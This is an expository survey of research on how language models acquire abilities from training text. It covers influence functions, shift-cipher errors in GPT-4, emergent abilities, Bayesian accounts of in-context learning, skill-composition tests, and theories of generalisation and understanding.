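Ruis and colleagues studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, and simple equations. The researchers chose types of problems that the models solved at least 80% of the time.

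The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which faced more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. The influential documents for these questions tended to demonstrate a method instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that gave the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) or a program that computes the slope. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with much discussion of code, appeared near the top of the rankings about ten times as often as chance would predict.

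A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with other slope questions, even when the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly lacked this pattern. To test whether similar wording explained it, the researchers repeated the experiment with similarly worded questions that needed no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. There was also no correlation between different kinds of mathematical problem. The models seem to have learned something general about slopes from these documents, but there is no sign that this helped them with equations.

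The missing answers are weaker evidence than the correlation, because they could not have been influential if they were not in the 5 million documents at all. The researchers searched part of the collection and found intermediate steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one. For slopes and equations, they found three steps in total. The claim that the models had answers available but relied on methods instead therefore rests mostly on single steps of arithmetic.

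The collection was also only a sample of the training text. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might depend on rare documents that the sample missed, which would reverse their conclusion. They consider this unlikely because subtraction and multiplication of small numbers are common, and for arithmetic this is convincing. The scores are also noisy, and the top-ranked document for one mathematical question was unrelated to its subject. The researchers did not measure the influence of the later training on instructions, although the models that gave the answers had gone through it.

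These results are also hard to connect to a circuit, because the models wrote out their steps and the influence scores cover the whole written solution. A page that explains slopes may have taught the model which steps to write down, while the ability to subtract 4 from 7 came from elsewhere. Claude's mistaken account of its own addition suggests that models can learn to describe a calculation separately from learning to do it. To tell the two apart, researchers could replace g(answer) with the slope of a measure of the circuit itself, such as how strongly a particular head attends to the first number. The formula allows this because it works for anything that varies smoothly with the weights. The ranking would then list the documents that strengthened that head.

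### Matching text and removing it

A simpler method is to search a model's training text for exact matches to pieces of its output. Barez and colleagues describe OLMoTrace (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which does this across trillions of tokens. It looks up phrases in a sorted index of every position in the text, much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. In one example, a model's short biography of the singer Celine Dion consisted largely of phrases from the training text.

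Such a match is good evidence of memorisation, but it does not prove that the model took the phrase from that document, and common phrases match by chance. The method helps little with translations or mathematical reasoning, where a model may combine many sources without copying any. Influence functions can in principle detect such sources, but they rely on the approximations described above.

Retraining avoids these approximations. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which O'Brien and colleagues (2026) removed texts related to dangerous biological knowledge from a training collection and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models did not acquire the knowledge, and it was difficult to bring out with further training. The removed texts were therefore necessary for the ability, at least in models of this size trained this way.

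However, this experiment concerned knowledge, which a model can get almost only from texts that contain it. A model may be able to learn a general skill such as addition from thousands of kinds of text, so if researchers remove one kind, it may just learn from another. Removing data can also change how much a model memorises from the rest. Borkar and colleagues (2025) found that deleting some people's personal information from the training data can make a model memorise more of what remains. So when an ability changes after researchers remove some documents, they still have to check what the model learned from the others.

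### Failures that the training task predicts

Researchers can also study where a model's behavior comes from by considering the task it was trained on. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that learning to predict text should affect how models perform even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. They predicted that models would do better when the task is common in text, when the correct answer is a probable piece of text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable.

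Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "cat" becomes "fdw". To decode a message, one counts back the same number of places, and someone who can do this for a shift of 3 can also do it for 2. On the web, though, the shifts are not equally common. Julius Caesar used 3, many explanations start with 1, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. The researchers told GPT-4 which shift to use, gave it an example and asked it to decode 100 ordinary sentences:

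| Shift | Sentences decoded correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | 51% |
| Each of the other 21 | Below 3% |

The difficulty of the counting cannot explain why GPT-4's accuracy drops from 76% with a shift of 3 to 2% with a shift of 2. The splitting of words into tokens cannot explain it either, since GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of a list of single-token words. How often each shift appears in text explains most of the pattern, but not all of it. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which was by far the most common in the web text the researchers counted. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of shifts.

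The probability of the answer mattered as well. With the shift fixed at 13, GPT-4 decoded only 13% of sentences whose words were in a scrambled order, compared with 51% of ordinary ones. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

p(answer | input) ∝ p(input | answer) · p(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well the coded message fits a proposed answer, and the second is how probable the answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. An imperfect decoder gives wrong answers some probability. Suppose the message ends in "owl", and an imperfect decoder makes the coded letters 100 times more probable if the word is "owl" than if it is "own". If "own" is 1,000 times more probable than "owl" at that point in the sentence, the decoder still favors "own" by ten to one. GPT-4 made this mistake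 when it changed "a bridge of their owl" to "a bridge of their own". With a shift of 10, where it could barely decode, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

The same pattern appeared in other tasks. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time but into reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time, and the web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often. The text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order. This shows that GPT-4 had no general trouble with reversing an order.

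McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for LLMs than others, not that LLMs cannot do them. Their evidence is also correlational, because they did not train models on text with different frequencies. They measured frequencies in public collections of web text, since OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data. But they derived their predictions from the training task before testing them, and they predicted particular errors, which few explanations of LLM behaviour do.

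The training task helps explain success too, as Radford and colleagues had expected. In a journal version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy and colleagues give the example of summarising, which a model practises whenever it predicts what follows "In summary". *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) places this approach at Marr's computational level, which concerns the goal of a computation and leaves the algorithm open. For example, GPT-4's scores on shift ciphers fit either a separate stored alphabet for each common shift or a general procedure that GPT-4 had learned to start only when it met a familiar shift.

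Some behavioural evidence supports the idea that models use stored alphabets or even stored words. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a later model, and found that its accuracy usually fell from the first letter of an answer to the third. Accuracy stayed level only for real English words with a shift of 3, which suggests that the model had memorised whole words in Caesar's cipher.

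### Models trained to reason

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the company's first model to be trained extensively with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and to write a long chain of steps before answering. If training shapes behaviour as McCoy and colleagues claim, this training should weaken the effects of text prediction without removing them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports roughly that result.

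On rare versions of tasks, o1 did far better than earlier models. GPT-4 solved only 3% of puzzles that involve joining the second letters of a list of words, while o1 solved 99.9%, about the same as with first letters. But o1's accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that start with "i", o1 did better with alphabetical order than with reverse alphabetical order. It also used many more reasoning tokens for a rare shift than for a common one, even when it got both right.

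*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) examined what written reasoning steps contribute to a model's accuracy at decoding shift ciphers. It compared accuracy at different shift sizes with the pattern each possible method would produce. If the model counted letter by letter and occasionally slipped, larger shifts should be harder. If it had memorised a common cipher, accuracy should jump at a shift of 13. If it favoured probable text, ordinary sentences should be easier to decode. All three patterns appeared, so the model was neither just recalling answers nor following an exact procedure.

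Some later models still had trouble with rare shifts. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which tests a way of writing better instructions, reports that its instructions improved decoding in weaker reasoning models, such as a low-effort version of o3-mini. The researchers suspect that the instructions help with wrapping round from the start of the alphabet to the end. All these models are well behind those of late 2026, whose training includes far more reinforcement learning, so their scores don't show what current models can decode. The finding that a change in training changed the pattern of errors in the expected direction is more likely to hold.

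### Abilities that appear suddenly

Comparing models of different sizes provides another kind of evidence. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks that require such an ability, models do no better than guessing up to a certain size and then improve steeply, so nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from smaller models. This could mean that models acquire a new mechanism once they are large enough.

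Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps may come from the way researchers keep score, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey. Many tests count an answer only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, a ten-token answer is right with probability p¹⁰. The table shows what happens when p rises in equal steps:

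| p for each token | Loss per token (−log p) | Whole answer right (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The score hardly moves between 0.50 and 0.65 per token, and on a test of 200 questions both models might well get all or nearly all of them wrong. The same per-token improvement, from 0.80 to 0.95, lifts the score from 0.11 to 0.60. Someone who plotted only the last column would see an ability appear suddenly, even though the loss had been falling steadily.

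The strict score is often the one that matters for judging what a model is good for, because a ten-digit sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. But the score's practical importance doesn't show how the model works, so it is not evidence of a new mechanism.

Some jumps remain whichever metric is used. The arithmetic above cannot explain a jump on a task whose answer is a single token, because the score is then just p. The small network that adds modulo 113 gives one-token answers, and its performance on new sums still rose abruptly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that smoother metrics remove some jumps but lists others that persist. For example, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting values, the scores can fall into two clusters, one for copies that have the ability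 and one for copies that lack it. The average over many copies may then rise gradually with model size even though hardly any copy scores in between.

Barez and colleagues report that Snell and colleagues (2024) found a way to predict some jumps in ability. Training small models further on a target task made the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. By measuring how far the threshold moved with more of this training, Snell and colleagues could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. If this holds for other tasks, an ability can be absent from small models and still be predictable, whereas the original definition treated absence and unpredictability as one property.

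Surveys in 2025 and 2026 still described the dispute as open, but the two sides disagree about less than they did. A steep curve on an all-or-nothing test is poor evidence of a new mechanism, since the table shows such a curve appearing with no change of mechanism. A new circuit can also form while the loss curve stays smooth, because the loss averages over many tokens and tasks and barely moves when the circuit matters for only a few of them. Showing when a circuit forms therefore requires measurements inside the model.

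### Following mechanisms through training

Researchers make these measurements on checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. In Olsson and colleagues' models, induction heads formed and the use of earlier text improved in the same window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The two changes could have had a common cause, so the team also altered the network's design. Induction heads normally rely on a head in an earlier layer to record the previous token. The team built that record into the attention calculation, so that a single layer was enough. One-layer models, which otherwise never develop this ability, then developed it, and deeper models improved earlier in training. Making the circuit easier to form brought the ability forward, which is much stronger evidence of cause than the timing alone.

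In other cases researchers know only the order in which things developed during training. According to Barez and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that attention patterns that follow the syntax of a sentence formed before a model's grammatical abilities improved sharply. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that circuits for recalling facts formed before the models acquired the facts. A circuit that forms first might be necessary for the later ability or just easier to learn.

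The order in which abilities emerge might also be an accident of one training run. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) compared runs with different random starting values and found that abilities generally emerged at similar stages, although some runs differed substantially. The usual order therefore seems to depend more on the data and the network's design than on chance, but a study of a single run could have been based on an exception.

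The order of the training material can affect which circuits a model forms. Bruijns and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on one task mostly before another formed separate circuits for the two. If this also happens in large models, two models with the same number of weights, the same training texts and similar scores could differ in how much their abilities share components. Llama's use of a single adder for hours, days and months might then be partly due to training on all three kinds of problem mixed together, though nobody has tested this.

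In nearly all of this work, researchers find a mechanism in the finished model and then search earlier checkpoints for its beginnings, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to make predictions before the outcome is known. In one of the few attempts, Stella Biderman and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast whether a model would memorise a particular passage, using smaller models and early checkpoints of the same run. Such forecasts are still undeveloped for broader abilities.

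### Joining a circuit to its history

The shift cipher would be a good test case for combining these methods. Researchers could train several small models on the same text, changing only how often the ciphers appear. Some models would see a shift of 2 as often as a shift of 3, and others would never see Caesar's cipher. If frequency is the cause, accuracy on each shift should change with how often it appears in training. Patching experiments on the finished models could then show whether each shift has its own stored alphabet or all shifts use one component that counts letters. Checkpoints saved during training would show whether the stored alphabets developed before the counting component.

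Combining the circuit with the scores would reveal more than either could alone. If adding examples of a shift of 2 also improved decoding for shifts of 4 and 5, and the models used a shared counting component, the examples would have taught a general procedure. Improvement on a shift of 2 alone would mean that the models had learned only the letter substitutions for that shift. If a model trained without Caesar's cipher still decoded a shift of 3 better than neighbouring shifts, frequency in the training data would be the wrong explanation for that model, however well it fits GPT-4.

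Such an experiment is practical only with small models, because retraining a model like Kimi K3 for each change to the text would be far too expensive. Outsiders also have neither the training text nor the checkpoints for most commercial chatbots. Researchers can study how a mechanism originates in a small model and then look for the same mechanism in a large one, but a match would not prove that both models learned it for the same reason.

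## Theories of why predicting text gives general abilities

The proposed experiment on shift ciphers would show which texts taught a small model to decode, but not why learning to predict text produces methods that work on new cases when a network could instead store phrases and repeat them. Theorists have looked for the reason in the training task, the structure of text and the kinds of solution networks tend to find.

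### Prediction and compression

With a base-2 logarithm, the training penalty of −log p for a token is also the number of bits a compression program would need to store the token using the model's predictions. A model that predicts a text better can therefore compress it into a smaller file, and learning any regularity in the text helps it do so.

Suppose the training text contains many sums of two numbers below 1,000. The answers run from 0 to 1,998, so a model that treats them all as equally likely has a loss of log₂ 1,999, or about 11 bits, per answer. A model that can add has almost no loss. The same is true of a model with a table of all one million answers, but the table takes up about 11 million bits, or 1.4 megabytes. A program for addition fits in a few lines and also works on longer numbers. A network that has to fit thousands of such tasks into its weights does better if it represents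 the rule for addition instead of the individual sums.

The same reasoning applies to whatever else shapes a text. Lists of Othello moves depend on the state of the board, and Othello-GPT learned to represent the board although it was trained only on moves. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give an example from ordinary language: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammar allows "they" to mean either group. Readers choose the councilmen because they know that demonstrations can turn violent and that councilmen dislike violence. If someone asks who feared violence, a model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of one bit, compared with zero for a person who is sure of the answer. Such questions seldom appear in texts, but Arora and Goyal expect the same misunderstanding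 to cause wrong predictions in nearby sentences.

They use this idea to explain how a small drop in loss can bring a large gain in ability. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect model cannot know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. For a family of models called Chinchilla, the loss with N weights and D training tokens follows the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

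where 1.69 is the unavoidable part. For 10 billion weights and a trillion tokens, the formula gives 2.03, of which 0.34 is avoidable. With ten times as many of both, the total falls by only about 8.5%, to 1.86, but the avoidable part halves to 0.17. Misunderstandings such as the one about the councilmen belong to the avoidable part.

Training may not find the rules that the penalty favors. It changes the weights in small steps and can settle on rules that predict nearly as well, as it did in the network whose taxi routes implied impossible streets. A rule also lowers the average loss less if it is rarely useful. Decoding a rare cipher improves so few predictions that the loss hardly changes, which fits GPT-4's failure with a shift of 2. People write most text and make mistakes, so a good predictor has to predict common errors too. The penalty therefore favors a model of what people write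 as well as a model of the world.

### The prompt as evidence about the task

The compression argument concerns pretraining, but models also learn tasks from examples in a prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that this ability follows from good prediction. To continue a document coherently, a model has to infer what kind of document it is. A short biography, for instance, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a model that recognises this pattern will predict "Polish".

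On this account, the model already has the task from pretraining, and the examples only identify it. In a simplified form, the prediction is an average over all possible tasks, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) · p(task | prompt)

Suppose that a task has a probability of 1% before the model reads any examples, and that each example is ten times as likely under this task as under the alternatives. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds by ten:

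| Examples in the prompt | Odds for the task | Probability of the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

Three examples are far too few to learn a task from nothing, but here they are enough to pick one out.

Real prompts contain jumps that ordinary text would not. A biography, for example, would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and his co-authors proved that a predictor can still identify the task if each example provides more evidence than the unnatural jumps take away. Its error rate then falls to the lowest possible level as examples accumulate. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence. The proof assumes that the model predicts its training text perfectly, so it does not show how a transformer might approximate such a predictor. It also assumes that the task is among the tasks in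 the training text.

To test the theory, the researchers generated 1,000 artificial documents from five sets of rules, totaling about 10 million tokens. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on them. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, as the theory predicts. It did not rise with more examples when all the training documents followed one set of rules, or when the prompts came from five new sets of rules.

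The theory does not explain some other results. The LSTM predicted ordinary text slightly worse than the two larger transformers, yet it got 96% of the prompts right, while they got 81% and 85%. How well a network predicts text therefore does not fully determine how well it learns from a prompt. Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, even though order does not affect the odds in the table, so the trained networks evidently only approximate the ideal calculation.

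The assumption about the mixture is hardest to reconcile with tasks such as the word puzzles invented to test GPT-3. Xie's team suggests that a model might handle some new tasks by combining familiar content with general operations such as copying or reordering, which could be how GPT-3 restores "lyinevitab" to "inevitably". *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, also mentions transformers that imitated the Bayesian calculation on classes of functions absent from their pretraining. Counting every combination of known operations as part of the mixture would save the theory, but it would then predict much less about which tasks a model will fail to learn.

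Later work extends the theory from artificial documents to LLMs. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops a Bayesian model meant to cover both learning from a prompt and steering a model's activations. If both work by changing the odds of a task, one should be able to substitute for the other. In the table, a change to the activations that multiplied the odds by ten would have the same effect as adding one example to the prompt.

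A prompt may also lead a model to the wrong task. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave open models examples of simple tasks and then asked the models to combine those tasks. The examples could make performance worse, because the models had trouble recognising the skills and putting them together correctly. One would expect this if the examples raised the probability of the simple tasks and lowered that of the combined one.

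### More combinations than a text can show

Arora and Goyal's theory is mainly about combinations of skills. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four skills from 1,000. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would divide into 3 billion passages of 100 tokens, so if each passage showed one set of four skills, the text would cover at most 7% of the sets. A model that can use most of the sets must have learned to combine skills in sets that never appeared in its training text.

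The strength of this calculation depends on how many skills each passage uses and how many skills there are in total. A passage that uses eight skills contains 70 different sets of four, so 3 billion such passages could in principle cover all 41 billion sets. But Arora and Goyal think there may be tens of thousands of skills. Even with 10,000 skills, there are about 416 trillion sets of four, and the same passages could cover only about 0.05% of them.

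Their theory makes three main assumptions:

- Loss falls with size as the formula for the Chinchilla models describes.
- Each piece of text requires a random selection of skills.
- Suitable multiple-choice questions about a text measure the avoidable part of the loss.

The theory does not need a list of the skills or an account of what combining them involves.

The random selection matters because a model's errors might otherwise all fall on a few skills. If every text needs eight randomly chosen skills, each error counts against all eight, which limits how many skills can have high error rates. If a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, the theorem guarantees that, for at least 80% of the skills, it makes mistakes on no more than 31% of the texts that need that skill. If each text needs 16 skills, this limit falls to 25%. Arora and Goyal conclude that more complex text should teach skills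 more effectively.

The same argument extends to combinations of skills. Suppose a larger model makes mistakes on 5% of texts instead of 10%. If we join the texts in pairs, at most 10% of the pairs contain a mistake. If each text uses eight skills, a pair of texts uses 16, which we can treat as eight pairs of skills. The calculation for single skills in the smaller model then applies unchanged to pairs of skills in the larger one. A tenfold increase in size roughly halves the avoidable loss, so it should make a model as good with pairs of skills as the smaller model was with single skills. Another tenfold increase should do the same for sets of four.

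This explains how models could become competent at combining skills as their predictions improve, but the theory relies on experiment for the fact that larger models predict better and doesn't explain why they do. The theory also assumes that skills occur together at random, which is doubtful because a legal contract and a love poem draw on rather different skills.

### Testing models on combined skills

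Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested the theory in *Skill-Mix*. They listed 101 skills that have Wikipedia entries, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. The model receives a topic and k random skills, and must write at most k − 1 sentences on the topic that illustrate all the skills. GPT-4 earned full marks for 94% of pairs, 52% of sets of four and 29% of sets of six. The open model LLaMA-2-70B-Chat earned them for 28% of pairs but only 2% of sets of three. These scores count the best of three attempts. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers spot-checked its grades.

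To estimate how many of GPT-4's combinations were new, they made the test harder. They removed 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text mentioned its name. GPT-4 now succeeded on 12% of sets of five and 8% of sets of six. They then estimated the number of times a particular set of skills and a topic would occur together in the training text:

expected occurrences = pₛᵏ · pₜ · L

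Here pₛ is the average frequency of a skill (at most 1.44%), pₜ is the average frequency of a topic (at most 0.22%), and L is the number of sentences (at most 50 billion). The result is 0.07 for five skills, so the training text should contain at most 7% of the possible combinations. Even if GPT-4 had succeeded on all of these, 42% of its successes would be on new combinations. For six skills, the share would be about 99%.

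The formula assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and her co-authors checked only for pairs. Writers may well use several rhetorical devices in the same passage, in which case the training text would contain more of the combinations than the formula predicts. The frequencies also come from a public collection of text, because GPT-4's training data is secret. The result for six skills would hold up under much larger errors of this kind than the result for five.

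Smaller models can learn to combine skills from examples. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on nearly 14,000 short texts written by GPT-4. The texts that combined two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. When the model had to combine three other skills, such as logic and common-sense reasoning, its success rate rose from 4% to 37%. A copy trained only on single-skill texts reached 5%, so the improvement came from practice in combining skills. The gains were small for larger combinations, from 1% to 9% with four skills and from 0% to 2% with five. The researchers note that improvement on skills left out of the training combinations goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory.

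Experiments with reinforcement learning also suggest that practising skills separately often does not teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills often solved more than 69% of the problems that needed one of them, but nearly always failed to generalise to problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems in which the first answer feeds into a second question. A model with 4 billion weights trained this way reached 69% accuracy on three-part problems, compared with 40% after training on single problems.

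*Select and Improve* (2026) varied what a model had seen before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved performance on algebra problems with three to five parts if the earlier examples included two-part problems, but without them it brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. An earlier study cited in the paper found that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they already had, so the two-part examples may not always be necessary.

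Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied what carries over in more detail using Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7). After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers and arrange the operations in new ways. They learned expressions that split the calculation evenly before lopsided ones, and some lopsided expressions remained difficult. New operations are harder still, and *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on basic skills helped little with tasks that also required an unpractised skill.

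When a model fails to combine skills it learned separately, training it on some combinations doesn't always help with others. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) added separately learned skills to a model with half a billion weights and then trained it to use certain pairs together. In one experiment, accuracy was 90.4% on those pairs but 10.4% on pairs whose first skill had been left out of the training pairs.

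These failures do not refute Arora and Goyal's theory, which assumes that training text routinely mixes skills. Ordinary text does this to some extent, since predicting even a simple news story may require arithmetic, geography and working out what "they" refers to. If the theory is right, pretraining works partly because its text seldom requires only one skill.

### Why networks that can memorise still generalise

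None of these theories explains why a network finds a general rule when it has room to memorise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct labels on a standard set of photographs in ten classes with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". Networks learned the random labels perfectly, with no change to the training settings, but were wrong on 90% of new pictures, no better than guessing. With the correct labels, the same kind of network did well on new pictures.

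Traditional theory attributes a model's good performance on new cases to a limit on what it can fit. If a model is too simple to fit noise, its success on the training data must reflect a real pattern. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that this reasoning fails here because the network can fit noise but still generalises well from real data. Developers often add explicit pressure towards simplicity, such as weight decay, but Zhang's team found this neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

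Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that older theories already cover such cases. A model can be able to represent very complicated solutions and still prefer simple ones. His main example is a polynomial, a sum of powers of x:

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w₁₅₀x¹⁵⁰

The fitting procedure penalises each coefficient, with larger penalties for higher powers. If the data lie on a straight line, the procedure uses only the first two terms, because they fit the data with the smallest penalty. If the data are pure noise, it uses the higher powers as well and fits the noise. This simple model behaves like the networks that learned random labels, and nobody considers it mysterious.

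Wilson measures the simplicity of a trained network by the size of the smallest file that can store it. For a file of C bits and n training examples, a standard theorem states that with 95% probability

test error ≤ training error + √((C · ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln 20) / 2n).

With 50,000 training pictures, the last term is 0.24 for a network that compresses to 8,000 bits, so its error rate on new pictures can exceed its training error by at most 24 percentage points. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes typically needs at least 166,000 bits for the labels alone. The last term is then more than 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem thus separates two cases that the traditional theory treats alike. Wilson cites a network with millions of weights for which a similar calculation guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% on the type of photographs Zhang used.

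The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a large network can have a small C. Wilson reports that, after training, a large network can compress to a smaller file than a small network, and that larger language models are more strongly biased towards simple sequences. He calls the reason an open question. One suggestion is that adding weights creates far more settings that fit the data simply than settings that overfit it. In support, he cites researchers who drew weights at random until a network fitted its training data, and found that it generalised about as well as networks trained in the usual way.

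Wilson's reply shows that enormous models can generalise well. It does less to explain where the preference for simplicity comes from, because C is computed only after training has found a compressible solution. The theorem also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data. Arora and Goyal point out that developers often show a model each text only once or a few times, so its loss on new text is almost the same as on its training text. Good prediction of similar text is therefore hardly puzzling. It is harder to explain why LLMs succeed on tasks that look quite different from the training text, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover those tasks.

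### A theory of learning and a test from inside

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers are beginning to assemble a more general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They describe present understanding as "primitive" and say that theory plays little role in how developers train models. But they see progress in simplified networks whose learning has an exact mathematical solution, in the limiting behaviour of very wide or deep networks, and in simple laws such as the one for the Chinchilla models' loss. They also cite methods for choosing training settings and patterns that recur across different networks.

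Simon and his co-authors think the main obstacle is complexity, because the data and millions of small updates interact in ways that are hard to calculate. They therefore want to predict overall quantities, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. A law for the average loss would not by itself explain how a model adds 36 and 59. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two fields to help each other.

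Studies of a model's internals can correct assumptions about which solutions are simple for it. Carrying digits is a short procedure when adding on paper, and the compression argument might lead one to expect an LLM to learn it. Lindsey and colleagues instead found that Claude estimates the size of the sum and finds its last digit in parallel. A transformer can perform many operations at once but has a limited number of layers, so it may learn a method with many parallel parts more easily than one with many successive steps. Predicting which method training will find requires a measure of simplicity suited to transformers.

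The theory of combined skills is harder to test in this way because it does not specify how a model combines them. If models succeed on new combinations by reusing components, disabling the component for one skill should worsen performance on every combination that includes that skill. Llama uses the same addition neurons for hours, days and months, which fits this prediction. *When Skills Fail to Compose* replaced activations and disabled parts of models to find out why combinations fail, but did not establish a common cause.

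The Bayesian account makes a more exact prediction. In the case with a 1% starting probability, each example multiplies the odds by ten, so the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount each time. If a model does something like this calculation, its activations might contain a quantity that grows in equal steps as it reads equally informative examples. Researchers could look for this quantity in function vectors, which represent the task, then raise it by one step and check whether the model answers as if it had read one more example. If the quantity grew as predicted but changing it had no effect, the model's answers might still follow Bayes' rule, but researchers would not yet have found the computation that produces them.

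## What evidence from inside a model can settle about understanding

Even a complete and correct account of how a model produces its answers would not by itself show that the model understands them. An argument for that conclusion needs two premises:

1. The model has some property E, such as a high test score or a certain circuit.
2. Anything with E understands the subject in question.

Experiments can establish the first premise. They cannot establish the second, which links the evidence to understanding, because it concerns what understanding is. Arguments that a model does not understand also need a premise of this kind. For example, concluding that BERT did not understand sentences because it relied on word overlap assumes that understanding a sentence takes more than matching words. Few people would dispute that assumption, but most such premises are more controversial.

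Psychologists face a similar problem when they use LLMs as models of the human mind. Shah and colleagues call the rule that connects a model's output to a human measure a linking hypothesis. For example, to predict how long people spend on a puzzle, one researcher might use the probability the model assigns to the right answer, and another might count the tokens it writes before answering. A model can resemble people under one rule but not the other.

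Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a 2022 survey that asked 480 researchers in natural-language processing whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. Of these, 51% said yes and 49% said no. The question covered possible future models, so the researchers were not disagreeing about the scores of existing ones. Some may have disagreed about what such training can produce, but others probably disagreed about what understanding requires.

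### Behaviour, organisation and contact with the world

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that suitable behaviour is enough, at least for having beliefs. In what he called the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict what it will do. A chess player does this when she expects a computer to protect its queen, although she knows nothing about its program. Dennett argued that a system really has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour in a wide range of cases. By extension, a model understands addition if we can predict its answers well by treating it as someone who understands addition.

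On this behavioural view, understanding requires more than a good score. Anyone who had treated GPT-3.5 as understanding what Sam could see in Ullman's stories would have predicted the wrong answers. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) offers a framework for making the requirement explicit by specifying the questions a system must handle and what counts as a good answer and a good explanation. Internal findings are only indirect evidence of understanding in this behavioural sense. They might indicate that a model will fail in a case nobody has tested, but they would add nothing if we already knew how it behaves in every case.

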